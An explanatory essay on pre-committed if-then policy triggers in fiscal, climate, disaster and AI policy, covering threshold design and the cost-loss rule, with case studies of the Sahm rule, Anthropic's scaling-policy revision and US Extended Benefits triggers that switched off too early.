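# If-then policy protocols in fiscal, climate and disaster policy, and what they teach about governing AI

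## What an if-then policy protocol is and why governments adopt one

An if-then policy protocol is a rule, adopted in advance, that ties a specific response to a specific finding. A government might commit to extending unemployment benefits if the unemployment rate passes a certain level, or to cutting water deliveries if a reservoir falls to a certain level. Policymakers debate and agree on the response before anyone takes the measurement, so officials already know what to do when the result comes in.

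In July 2025, Rishi Bommasani and nineteen co-authors proposed this kind of rule for artificial intelligence in *Science*. Near the end of the article, they wrote that protocols mapping evidence to policy responses are "adopted in many mature policy domains", and listed fiscal, climate and disaster policy. They added that such protocols allow parties to work together on the response even if they disagree about when specific evidence will appear. The article does not name a protocol from any of these fields, work through an example or cite a source for the claim. It leaves the relationship between evidence and action in AI policy to future work.

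### The parts of a protocol

Take an invented county that salts its roads in winter. Its council has adopted a rule with eight parts.

| Part | In the county's rule |
|---|---|
| Indicator | The temperature of the road surface on the river bridge |
| Who measures it | A weather firm that earns the same however often the lorries go out |
| Threshold | 1 °C |
| Response | Three lorries salt the main roads every evening |
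| Who pays | A winter fund, which the council fills each October |
| Off-trigger | Readings above 3 °C on two evenings in a row |
| Escape clause | If the salt store falls below 200 tonnes, the council may suspend the rule and keep the rest for the hospital road |
| Review date | The first council meeting in May |

The full condition for sending out the lorries, the trigger, is a reading at six in the evening that is both 1 °C or less and lower than the reading an hour before. Many real triggers add a second requirement like this to the threshold, about duration or comparison, because a single number can cross a threshold without any meaningful change in conditions. The gap between 1 °C and 3 °C serves a similar purpose for stopping. If one number were used for both starting and stopping, the crews would start and stop with every mild evening.

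A protocol can fail unnoticed because of details such as who measures and who pays. A haulier who was paid per night and also ran the sensor would have an incentive to report too many cold nights. If no money is set aside for the response, nobody will be sent out. The review date lets the council correct a badly chosen threshold in May, when the roads aren't icy and no one has an immediate stake in the decision.

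The council wrote the escape clause into the rule, where anyone could read it in October. An override, by contrast, is a later decision to cancel or change the response even though the reading met the trigger.

### How automatic the response is

Automaticity is how far the response follows without a new decision by anyone. The county could choose among four grades.

1. The response follows by itself. The haulier's contract obliges the lorries to leave whenever the weather firm publishes a qualifying reading.
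2. The response follows unless someone overrides it. The lorries leave at seven unless the duty manager cancels them before then.
3. The trigger obliges someone to decide. The manager must choose by seven and record a reason, and "no" is a permitted answer.
4. The trigger only advises. The manager receives a message and may ignore it.

A useful way to classify a real rule is to ask what happens if nobody makes a decision. The roads are still salted under the first two grades but not under the other two, and in only one of those two has the manager broken a duty by failing to decide. Real rules fall between the grades, and practice can differ from the text. If a manager cancels the lorries every night, for example, an automatic rule works in practice as advice.

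### What a protocol is not

A fixed limit, such as the bridge's weight limit, applies all the time and doesn't depend on a reading. Buol and Vaughan (2003) make the same distinction in *Rules vs. Discretion*, a short essay for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, using two rules for flood relief. They call "No relief, ever" non-activist because it prescribes one course of action in all circumstances. A rule that caps relief at 10 percent of a property's value before the flood is activist because the government responds to the flood, in a way it settled beforehand. An if-then protocol is an activist rule in this sense.

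A contingency plan describes what the county could do in a blizzard but leaves it to someone to declare the blizzard. It becomes a protocol when a measured condition starts the plan. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date, regardless of the evidence by then. A protocol may contain one. The county's review date is similar but weaker, since the rule continues after May unless the council changes it.

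### Speed

The council meets once a month, but frost can arrive within an afternoon. If councillors had to debate whether to send the lorries each cold evening, the lorries would leave too late. Because the council decides in October when to send them, crews can respond to a temperature reading without waiting for a debate, though they still need time to load and drive.

The AI publication Transformer made this case during the dispute over SB 1047, a Californian bill on the safety of large AI models. If legislators wait until a model shows a dangerous capability, and a law then takes another 24 months, the law may come too late. The 24 months is an assumption, but the argument does not depend on the exact figure. The same article called it premature to put particular commitments into law, because nobody yet knew well enough which capabilities to look for or how to test for them.

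A government that decides early can respond faster, but it decides with less knowledge, and the drafters may not have foreseen the event that occurs. Buol and Vaughan give the example of a river that seldom floods and one year sweeps away the homes of people who had no reason to expect it. Officials could help them if they had discretion, but not under a strict no-relief rule.

### Credibility

The argument for rules that economists cite most comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), which showed that a government that always does what is best in the circumstances can end up with a worse result than one that has committed to a rule in advance. This can happen even when the legislature acts quickly and the government is competent, well informed and acting in good faith.

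One of their examples is a flood plain. Society would prefer that nobody build there, but once there are houses, it would rather pay for dams and levees than let the houses flood. Builders can predict this, so they put up the houses, and the army engineers then build the dams. Announcing that no dams will be built doesn't deter the builders, because everyone can see that the government will later have good reason to go back on it.

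The mathematics takes two periods. Let S be the social objective, x₁ and x₂ what people do in each period, and π₁ and π₂ the government's policies. What people do first depends on the policy they expect later, so x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂), and then x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂). A government that chooses π₂ when the second period arrives takes x₁ as given and sets

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government that could bind itself at the start would count one more effect:

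∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁) = 0.

The extra term is the effect of the later policy on earlier behaviour, which in this example is the building of houses by people who expect dams. The two conditions agree only if that effect is zero or makes no difference to S. Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation. If the public foresees that a central bank will be tempted to inflate to reduce unemployment, wages and prices adjust in advance, and the country gets the inflation without lower unemployment. The work contributed to their 2004 Nobel Prize.

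The extra term also shows the limit of the argument. Frost does not depend on what the council has promised, so if only the weather mattered, a credible rule would be worth no more than a sensible manager. But the haulier decides in September whether to buy a third lorry, and he will not buy it if he suspects that the council will balk at the bill in January.

Buol and Vaughan apply the point to banking. Suppose supervisors say informally that they will close any bank whose capital falls below 5 percent of its assets. Closing a bank is expensive, so they may let it stay open, and bankers who expect this will let their capital run down. A trigger that forces supervisors to act gives bankers a reason to keep capital well above the threshold. A 1991 United States law introduced such triggers. It requires supervisors to respond in prescribed ways when a bank falls below its thresholds, but leaves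 them discretion over closures above those levels. Buol and Vaughan add that a supervisor with independence and a reputation for keeping promises might get the same result without a rule.

Kydland and Prescott's 1977 paper is an imperfect basis for if-then protocols, for two reasons. First, they thought constant tax rates and constant growth of the money supply were safer than responsive rules until economists had a tested theory of the business cycle and understood what the responses would do. Second, they wanted rules to be simple enough that any deviation would be obvious, and slow to change except in emergencies. They suggested that rules passed by Congress take effect only after two years, but that delay would protect a bad threshold as well as a good one.

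### Agreement without a shared forecast

The *Science* article bases its case on disagreement rather than on speed or credibility. Negotiators have long handled such disagreements with contracts whose terms depend on how an uncertain event turns out. The Program on Negotiation's *Try a Contingent Contract if You Can’t Agree on What Will Happen* describes a home remodeler who promises to finish a room in two months and a customer who doubts it. If the price falls with each week of delay, both can sign without either having to persuade the other.

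*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024), a forerunner of the *Science* article, proposed a blueprint that would match conditions, such as a specific model capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. People could then make progress on the right course of action without agreeing on how likely each condition was. The blueprint was the last of four milestones, after three research tasks, and the document did not match any specific condition to a response.

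Holden Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, gives an example of an if-then protocol for AI. The general form is "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", and deployment or development is delayed if they are not. In the paper's example, the capability is advising someone without deep expertise well enough to give them a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may deploy a model with this capability only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it.

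Set out in steps, with the assumptions that both texts leave partly unstated, the argument runs as follows.

1. The parties disagree about whether or when a certain piece of evidence will appear.
2. They agree on what would be right to do if it did appear.
3. They will all recognise the evidence when they see it.
4. Until then the rule costs little, so a party that thinks the evidence remote gives up little by signing.
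5. A party that expects the evidence soon also expects the response soon, and so has something to gain.
6. The rule will still be in force when the evidence arrives.
7. So both have reason to sign now, and nobody has to win the argument about timing.

The Carnegie Endowment paper states the fourth and fifth steps almost in these terms, saying that people who think the capability is far off can expect the commitment to require little beyond running tests. On the third step, the paper says testers will probably never be able to rule the capability out entirely. The sixth step has the least support. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to hold companies back from large commercial opportunities in the long run, and he looked to regulation for that. He also suggested an escape clause for a developer whose less careful rivals were close to overtaking it.

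Economic theory gives a reason for caution even if every step holds. In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) point out that a trade based on different tastes is unobjectionable, since tastes cannot be wrong, but a trade based on incompatible beliefs may mean that at least one party is mistaken. They therefore require, in addition to unanimity, that there be some shared belief under which every party would still want the deal. In the county example, one councillor thinks hard winters are over, and another expects one next year. If both think salting is worth the money on a freezing night, and the sensor and the store cost little, a single forecast between theirs would justify both votes. But if the first councillor thinks salting is a waste on any night, and votes for the rule only because he is sure the lorries will never leave, there may be no shared forecast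 under which both would vote for it. In that case the second step has failed, although the unanimous vote hides the failure.

He is also the councillor most likely to resist the rule in the first hard December. He voted for it easily because he thought the chance of having to pay was near zero. As the readings fall, the expected cost rises, and he has more reason to question the sensor, propose a threshold of −2 °C or claim there is an emergency. As in the flood plain example, the promise suited everyone when they made it, but one party later has good reason to break it. A councillor who expected ice and has seen three mild winters may instead want to raise the threshold to 4 °C.

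AI has already produced a case very close to what the objection predicts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions between September 2023 and April 2026. The number of versions is weak evidence for the objection, since a new kind of rule ought to change as its authors learn. The reasons for the February 2026 version are stronger evidence. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the revision, reported that the company's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the implied safeguards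 ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or doing something with much the same effect. He did not think it was a good idea for Anthropic to pause on its own.

Karnofsky describes the change as fixing design flaws. He wrote that he had never counted on a voluntary pause and had come to find binding commitments harder to get right than he once thought. In his account, even a rule that a company can revise makes falling short embarrassing, and that was enough to push Anthropic into safeguards it would otherwise have neglected. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that a company has not committed to pausing "if you can simply change the commitment any time".

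Both can be right because they concern different benefits. A revisable rule can get people to prepare. But the party that expected the evidence early thought it was getting a response that would arrive with the evidence, and a revisable rule cannot give it that. Such a response requires the sixth step to hold, and disagreement about timing does nothing to secure that step. Securing it takes the three features from the credibility argument: an indicator that the party bearing the burden of the response does not measure, a threshold that this party cannot move alone or quickly, and a response that goes ahead unless someone openly stops it.

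## How a trigger is chosen: false alarms, missed events and lead time

The council in the road-salting example chose a threshold of 1 °C, but it could have chosen −1 °C or 3 °C. Each choice produces a different mix of four outcomes. A hit is an evening when the lorries go out and the road would otherwise have frozen. A false alarm is an evening when they go out and no frost comes. A miss is an evening when they stay in and frost forms. A correct silence is an evening when they stay in and the road stays clear.

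If a council sent out its gritting lorries whenever a temperature sensor fell to 3 °C, they would go out on many mild evenings but miss very few frosts. With a trigger of −1 °C, they would rarely go out unnecessarily, but they would miss more frosts. As long as the council keeps the same sensor, it can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other.

*Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) measures the trade-off between false alarms and missed events for a model that warns of rare events in financial securities. With a threshold meant to allow one false alert per security every two years, the model detected 11.5 percent of the events. Allowing one false alert a year raised the share to 24.1 percent, and allowing two raised it to 42.5 percent. The median lead time also rose, from 5.4 to 6.5 trading days.

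### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding how many false alarms to accept. Let p be the probability of the event, C the cost of acting, and B the loss that acting would avoid. If the total loss from an unprotected event is L, someone who does nothing expects to lose p × L. Someone who acts pays C for certain and still expects to lose p × (L − B), because protection may be incomplete. Acting is cheaper when

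C + p × (L − B) < p × L, which simplifies to p × B > C.

Acting is worthwhile when the probability of the event exceeds C/B, where C is the cost of acting and B is the loss that acting would prevent. *Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) describes the case in which protection is complete, so B equals the full loss, L. If acting costs a tenth of that loss, it is worthwhile whenever the forecast probability is above 10 percent.

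Suppose salting the roads costs £2,000 an evening and prevents £10,000 of damage if ice forms. C/B is 0.2, so the lorries should go out when the chance of ice is above 20 percent. Over 100 winter evenings, the forecast chance of ice is 2 percent on 50 evenings, 10 percent on 30, 40 percent on 10 and 80 percent on 10. If the forecasts are accurate, ice forms on 1, 3, 4 and 8 of those evenings respectively, or 16 in all.

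| The lorries go out | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct silences | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 16 | 84 | £160,000 |
| When the forecast is 80% | 8 | 2 | 8 | 82 | £100,000 |
| When it is 40% or more | 12 | 8 | 4 | 76 | £80,000 |
| When it is 10% or more | 15 | 35 | 1 | 49 | £110,000 |
| Always | 16 | 84 | 0 | 0 | £200,000 |

Following the rule is the cheapest policy, even though the council salts unnecessarily on 8 of 20 evenings and misses 4 frosts. Palmer and Richardson would score the rule against two benchmarks. Without a forecast, the council's cheapest option is never to salt, which costs £160,000. With perfect foresight, it would salt only on the 16 frosty evenings, at a cost of £32,000. The rule saves £80,000 of the possible £128,000, or about 63 percent.

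The answer depends heavily on B, the cost of an icy night. If B were £50,000, C/B would be 4 percent, and the cheapest policy would be to salt at any forecast of 10 percent or more. The lorries would then go out unnecessarily on 35 of 50 evenings, so a councillor who looked only at the false alarms would think the trigger was faulty, even though it was the cheapest option.

The rule also requires the probabilities to be right. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a weather-forecasting model, notes that C/B is the best threshold when forecasts are perfectly calibrated, meaning that ice follows a 20 percent forecast one time in five. A thermometer gives no probability, so the council would have to look through past winters for the temperature at which the road froze on about one evening in five, and use that as its threshold.

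A government that worries more about one ruinous year than about the average cost should act at a lower probability than C/B. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, simulated months in which a damaging event had a 1 in 30 chance of occurring each day and protection cost a tenth of the loss. The average monthly loss was lowest when the system gave false alarms on 8 percent of uneventful days, but the loss exceeded in only one month in a hundred was lowest at 23 percent. The gap widens as events become rarer.

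### Lead time

So far we have assumed that the response works as soon as someone orders it. Salting roads takes an evening, but building a water treatment plant takes years. If the response is slow, the trigger has to come well before the harm.

Suppose an indicator rises by r a year and the response takes T years. It will rise by r × T while the response is under way. To be ready when the indicator reaches the harmful level H, the government must start when it is at

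H − r × T.

Suppose a town's well water becomes unsafe at 50 milligrams of nitrate per litre. The level is rising by 1.5 milligrams a year, and a treatment plant takes six years to plan and build. The level will rise by 9 milligrams in that time, so the trigger must be at 41 milligrams. If the laboratory's readings can be 2 milligrams too low, a reading of 39 could mean a true level of 41, so the town should start at 39.

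Some indicators grow by doubling. If one doubles every d months, a level X becomes X × 2^(T/d) after T months. Setting this equal to H gives a trigger of

H × 2^(−T/d).

Suppose the number of hospital patients in an outbreak doubles every month, and the hospitals have 200 beds for them and need three months to open more. The trigger must be 200 × 2^(−3), or 25 patients. If late reports can make the count 20 percent too low, the trigger should be a count of 20. About nine in ten beds will still be empty then, so it will be hard to persuade people that there is an emergency.

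Mistakes about timing matter much more when the indicator keeps doubling. A year's delay in finishing the treatment plant puts nitrate 1.5 milligrams over the limit, while a month's delay in adding beds leaves 400 patients for 200 beds. The number of patients also reaches 400 if it doubles every three weeks rather than every four, because a twelve-week response then leaves time for a fourth doubling. The formula applies to anything that doubles at a steady rate, as some measures of AI capability have done.

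T starts when the true level passes the trigger, so it includes the wait for the next measurement, the time to publish it and any time officials take to decide, as well as construction. If the town tests a well once a year, the wait can add almost a year to T.

### Readiness steps, duration and stopping

An early trigger gives more time to act but is more likely to be a false alarm. Governments can reduce this tradeoff by splitting the response into a cheap readiness step and an expensive activation step, each with its own trigger. The cost-loss rule supports this, because a step with a low cost C is worth taking even when the probability p is low.

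In the outbreak example, suppose the hospitals need the first of the three months to find nurses and plan the wards, which costs little, and the other two to train the nurses and buy equipment, which costs a lot. They begin planning at 25 patients. A month later, if the outbreak has kept growing, there are 50 patients and they begin the training and buying. The new beds are still ready when the count reaches 200. If the outbreak stops at 40, the hospitals have paid only for the planning.

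Preparation that needs no trigger can also shorten the lead time required for action. *Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) describes how the Uganda Red Cross planned to act on flood forecasts. It assumed that staff would buy supplies and train volunteers at the start of each flood season. They could then hand out water-purification supplies in four days and move food to high ground in seven, so forecasts four and seven days ahead were enough.

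A duration requirement reduces false alarms from noisy readings. *Nowcasting Solar Energetic Particle Events for Mars Missions* (2025) tests warnings of solar radiation for astronauts. On the surface of Mars, with a threshold 25 percent above normal radiation, a quarter of the warnings based on a single reading were false. When the system required two high readings in a row, none were false. In deep space, requiring a second reading allowed a lower threshold, 9 percent above normal instead of 15, without any false alarms. Waiting for the second reading delays the warning, and that delay must be added to T.

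The cost-loss rule also explains why the threshold for stopping should often differ from the one for starting. Part of the county's cost is calling in drivers and loading the lorries. Once it has paid for that, another evening of salting costs less, so a smaller chance of ice justifies it. Austin, Texas, by contrast, tightened and relaxed its COVID-19 restrictions at the same threshold, but the model behind the rules kept each stage in place for at least two weeks.

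### Backtests

A government can test a trigger on past data before adopting it. The recession rule that the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 illustrates the uses and limits of such a backtest. Her indicator is the current three-month average of the US unemployment rate minus the lowest three-month average in the past year. It signals a recession when it reaches 0.5 percentage points.

*Has the Recession Started?* (Michaillat and Saez, 2024) found that the Sahm rule detected all nine US recessions between 1960 and 2022 without a false alarm, on average 2.1 months after they began. A lower threshold would have made the rule faster, but its indicator also reached 0.5 points in June 2003, when there was no recession. Michaillat and Saez therefore added job vacancies, which usually fall as unemployment rises. Their indicator rises only when both measures worsen, and it is less noisy because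 the two tend to give misleading signals at different times. This allowed them to use a threshold of 0.3 points, which cut the average delay to 0.8 months. The new rule detected every recession back to 1929 without a false alarm, whereas the Sahm rule fails before 1960.

In spring 2024, the indicator that combines unemployment and vacancies crossed 0.3 points. Sahm's rule followed in the July data, but only because the official unemployment rate is rounded to one decimal place. Sahm's indicator was 0.53 with rounding and 0.49 without it. The Dallas Fed has noted that there is little real difference between a labour market at 0.49 and one at 0.51, but an automatic rule would treat them differently, so its drafters have to specify even the rounding. *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) reported that Sahm was not worried that the country was in recession at that moment.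 By April 2026 the body that dates US recessions had not declared one for 2024 or 2025, according to *The Sahm Rule Explained*, an article by the data vendor DatasetIQ. If that holds, two rules with perfect records from 1960 to 2022 both gave a false alarm in 2024.

Michaillat and Saez also set an upper threshold of 0.8 points, the highest value that would have caught every recession from 1960 to 2022, and treated readings between the lower and upper thresholds as uncertain. The August 2024 reading of 0.54 was about halfway between the two, which they translated into a 48 percent chance of recession. A pair of thresholds like this suits a two-stage trigger, where reaching the lower one starts preparations and reaching the upper one activates the policy.

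A perfect backtest is weaker evidence than it looks because many rules can achieve one. *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025) identifies 1,028 recession rules that make no errors on US data from 1929 to 2025. It chooses among them with tests that fit a rule to data up to a past year and score it on later years. After a slowdown set off an early warning, the method added the slowdown to the data and raised the lower threshold to 0.47 points, which removed the warning. This is a sensible way to learn, but it makes the rule's record perfect again, and a reader who sees only the new record will not know that the previous version failed.

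A threshold that works in one country may not work in another. Sahm's indicator performs poorly in Japan with the 0.5-point threshold used in the United States, according to *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026).

### Simulating a rule before adopting it

Past data come from a time when nobody was following the rule. This matters little for frost, which the council's decisions don't affect, but a great deal in a fishery, where this year's catch limit affects how many fish there are next year, and so the next reading and the next limit.

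Fisheries managers use simulations to test their harvest control rules, which turn estimates of a fish stock into catch limits. *Management strategy evaluation* (Punt, Butterworth and colleagues, 2014) describes the method. Managers and fishers first say what they want, which normally includes a high average catch, a fairly steady catch from year to year, and a healthy stock. Analysts then build several models of the fishery, because they do not know which assumptions about breeding, migration or climate are right. In each simulated year, the model generates survey data with realistic errors, the rule turns the data into a catch limit, the boats fish, and the remaining fish breed. The analysts know the true size of the simulated stock, so they can see when a rule that relies only on the survey data would let it collapse. They run every candidate rule in every model and compare the results.

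South Africa first chose rules for its anchovy fishery this way, and the International Whaling Commission has used the method since the late 1980s. Punt and colleagues recommend that managers schedule formal reviews and specify in advance the exceptional circumstances in which they may set a rule's result aside. They warn that a badly conducted evaluation can be less useful than the traditional approach of making one best assessment and giving advice case by case. Even a well-tested rule depends on its models. The catch rule for Pacific sardine, used from 1998 to 2012, needed revision after new information changed the estimated link between the environment and the number of young fish.

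In *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021) used simulated epidemics to find thresholds for Austin's staged COVID-19 rules. The thresholds had to keep lockdowns short while giving at least a 95 percent chance that intensive care would not run out of beds. The indicator was the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions, and the strictest stage began above 120 a day. They chose the thresholds using 300 simulated epidemics and tested them on 300 others.

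| Thresholds | Median days in strictest stage | Chance of exceeding intensive care capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for Austin | 14 | 2.7% |
| Based on France's share of intensive care beds in use | 39 | 38% |
| Based on Harvard's count of new cases | 42 | 0% |

The French indicator did worse on both measures. Patients usually enter intensive care after they have been admitted to hospital, so many more infections have already happened by the time intensive care beds fill up. Because of this delay, the indicator leaves less lead time whatever threshold is chosen.

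This comparison comes from the designers' own model, but Austin also used the system in the winter of 2020–21. In October 2020 the city's hospitals cut their estimate of available intensive care beds from 331 to 200, so the team lowered the triggers. The city entered the strictest stage on 23 December, and the number of patients in intensive care peaked just below 200 on 12 January. One winter can't show that other thresholds would have failed, but without the revision the restrictions would have started later, with almost no beds to spare.

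### Where the method fails

All these methods depend on records of past events, but the disasters that governments most want to prevent are rare. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues had 2,014 days of matching forecasts and river readings from Uganda, and the Red Cross was willing to act in vain up to half the time. To test how far they could trust such a short record, they drew 10,000 random samples from it. With the trigger set at a 30 percent forecast chance of flooding, the system acted in vain more than half the time in 24 percent of the samples. Raising the trigger to 70 percent reduced this only to 18 percent, so a stricter threshold could not make up for the missing data. A high river also does not always cause damage, a mismatch that insurers call basis risk.

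B may also be unknown. Palmer and Richardson include human suffering in the loss, but their rule works only if someone puts a number on it. The Red Cross avoided this by asking its disaster managers how many times out of ten they would accept acting in vain. They settled on about five for the actions they kept, and dropped evacuation because about a quarter of those asked would not accept a single false alarm. If five in ten is their break-even point, they implicitly valued B at twice C. This question is easier to answer than how much a flood would cost, but it doesn't account for missed events, so a trigger that almost never fires could meet a limit on false alarms and still miss nearly every flood.

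The third failure comes from how people react to the trigger. Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, a former chief economist of the Bank of England, holds that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The essay *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that he did not say the better-known version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways that relying on a metric can go wrong.

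The obvious risk is manipulation. A town that wants to avoid paying for a treatment plant could test its well in the month when nitrate is lowest. The reading would stay under 39 milligrams while the water got worse, and the town would lose the lead time it had calculated.

The link between low readings and accidents can also break down when everyone is honest and the response works. Before the county salted its roads, accidents often followed a reading below 1 °C. Once lorries salt the roads on those evenings, accidents become rare. If the council then counts accidents at its May review, nearly every correct alarm will look false, and it may lower the threshold or cancel the contract. To judge the trigger fairly, the council has to count frosts or compare the salted roads with similar unsalted roads.

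## Unemployment benefits in the United States that lengthen when joblessness rises

The United States has had an if-then protocol for unemployment benefits since 1970. A worker who loses a job can usually draw state benefits for up to 26 weeks, but in a recession many people need longer to find work. The Extended Benefits programme adds 13 or 20 weeks in any state where unemployment passes a set level. The Department of Labor publishes each state's figures, and the extra payments start and stop without anyone making a new decision.

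### The indicators and the triggers

The programme measures unemployment in two ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*, a 2019 guide by the research staff of the US Congress, defines the insured unemployment rate as the number of people claiming regular state benefits divided by the number in jobs that the system covers. The rate comes from claims records, so officials get a new figure every week. It leaves out the self-employed, people who have just started looking for work, and people who are eligible but do not claim. It also leaves out people who have used up their regular benefits, even if they are now drawing extended ones.

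The total unemployment rate comes from a monthly household survey and covers the whole labour force. It is usually higher than the insured unemployment rate, because many unemployed people do not claim benefits.

Every state must use the first trigger in the table below, and a state may add either of the other two. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026) gives the terms.

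| Trigger | Threshold | Comparison with earlier years | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured rate (mandatory) | 5% | At least 120% of the average for the same 13 weeks in the two previous years | 13 |
| Insured rate (optional) | 6% | None | 13 |
| Total rate (optional) | 6.5%, or 8% for the longer extension | At least 110% of the rate for the same period in either of the two previous years | 13, or 20 at the higher threshold |

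The insured rate is averaged over 13 weeks and the total rate over three months. The extra weeks are not cumulative, so nobody can draw more than 20. The weekly payment equals the worker's regular benefit. When a state no longer meets any trigger, payments stop at once for everyone, including a person who has drawn only two of their 13 weeks.

The federal government and the state each pay half the cost of the extra weeks of benefits, out of taxes on employers. This gives states a reason to avoid the more sensitive triggers, and before the pandemic only ten had adopted the one based on the total unemployment rate. In March 2020 the federal government temporarily took over the whole cost. Thirteen states then adopted that trigger, with a clause that ended it when the full federal funding ended.

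### How the comparison with earlier years ends benefits too soon

Claims for unemployment benefits rise and fall with the seasons, so comparing this January with last January is reasonable. Some researchers think lawmakers included the comparison for this reason, since adjusting every state's weekly claims for the season would have been difficult and expensive. But the comparison also means that unemployment has to be both high and well above its level of a year or two ago to meet the trigger.

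A hypothetical state has adopted the total-rate trigger. For two winters before a recession begins, its total unemployment rate is 4 percent and its insured unemployment rate is 2 percent.

| Winter | Total rate | Total rate needed | Insured rate | Insured rate needed | Extra weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 9.0% | 6.5% | 5.5% | 5.0% | 20 |
| Fourth | 10.0% | 6.5% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 20 |
| Fifth | 9.8% | 9.9% | 5.6% | 6.8% | 0 |

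In the fifth winter, the total rate has to be at least 110 percent of the rate in one of the two previous winters. The lower of those was 9.0 percent, so the threshold is 9.9 percent, and the state's rate is a tenth of a point below it. The insured rate has to reach 120 percent of the average of 5.5 and 5.8 percent, or about 6.8 percent. It is 5.6 percent, which is also too low for the optional 6 percent trigger. Benefits stop, although unemployment is higher than when they started.

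If the total unemployment rate jumps and then stays level, it will always fail this comparison after two years, whether that level is 7 percent or 15 percent. The longer a slump lasts, the more likely its own high unemployment is to become the baseline.

Congress noticed the problem after the 2008 financial crisis and let states look back three years instead of two until the end of 2013. California's extended benefits still ended in May 2012, when the total unemployment rate was 10.9 percent, higher than the 9.7 percent when they began in March 2009. Nearly 100,000 people lost their payments, according to *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely* (Bell, Hedin and colleagues, 2021).

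### An indicator that leaves out the long-term unemployed

California might still have kept its benefits through the insured unemployment rate, but that was only 3.89 percent. Bell and his co-authors at the California Policy Lab recalculated the rate to include people on extended benefits and on a temporary federal extension, and got 7.56 percent, which would have kept the programme going until about September.

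Since a 1980 change in the law, the insured rate has excluded people on extended benefits, so the programme lowers its own indicator as people move onto it. Suppose a state has a million covered workers and 60,000 of them claim regular benefits, a rate of 6 percent. Six months later nobody has found a job, but 15,000 people have used up their 26 weeks and moved to extended benefits. The insured rate falls to 4.5 percent, the state no longer meets the 5 percent threshold, and the 15,000 lose their payments.

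During the pandemic in 2020, every state except South Dakota started paying extended benefits. Bell and colleagues found that by April 2021 the programme had ended early in 33 states and territories, where more than 300,000 people had been drawing extended benefits, because the insured unemployment rate leaves out people on extensions. In Minnesota the payments stopped in December 2020, when the official rate was 4.80 percent. With people on extensions included, it was 7.41 percent and rising.

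The comparison with earlier years did little harm this time, because unemployment had been so low before the pandemic that almost any rate passed the test. The total-rate trigger was a better safeguard, but only about half the states had it by then, and it did not always help. When the Department of Labor announced that Michigan's extended benefits would end in April 2021, about one worker in ten there was still claiming unemployment benefits, but the state's total rate was 6.4 percent, just under the threshold.

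The study doesn't show how many of the 300,000 were left without any benefits. Many could move to a temporary federal extension that Congress lengthened in December 2020 and again in March 2021. The study offers stronger evidence about the rule than about hardship, because it recalculates the indicator week by week and finds that the payments would have continued.

### What Congress passed instead

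In both recessions Congress created emergency programmes much larger than the automatic one, Extended Benefits. Emergency Unemployment Compensation ran from July 2008 until December 2013. Yearly figures from the Congressional Research Service add up to about $231 billion for this programme and $29 billion for Extended Benefits. Without the emergency programme, Extended Benefits would probably have paid out more, because it would have covered some of the same people.

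In 2020 and 2021 Congress added three large programmes.

| Programme | What it did | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Pandemic Unemployment Compensation | Added $600 a week to benefits, later $300 | $443.6 billion |
| Pandemic Unemployment Assistance | Paid people whom regular benefits exclude, such as the self-employed | $131.8 billion |
| Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation | Added weeks for people who had used up other benefits | $85.3 billion |

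These programmes did things that the permanent Extended Benefits programme could not do under any trigger, such as raising the weekly payment and covering the self-employed. But each depended on Congress acting in time. The emergency programme of 2008–13 lapsed five times. The $600 supplement ended in July 2020, and the $300 one did not begin until late December. Two of the pandemic programmes lapsed that December for only a few days, but about 185,000 Californians used up their benefits early and could not claim again until March.

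The pandemic programmes had no off-trigger. They all ended on 4 September 2021, a date Congress had picked six months earlier. Extended Benefits does have an off-trigger, but it is badly designed and can end the benefits too soon.

### The Sahm rule and automatic payments

Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, designed the Sahm rule in 2019 to trigger payments to households. The rule signals a recession when unemployment rises half a percentage point above its recent low. People now use it mainly to monitor the economy, though Sahm told MIT Sloan that "it's the checks that matter."

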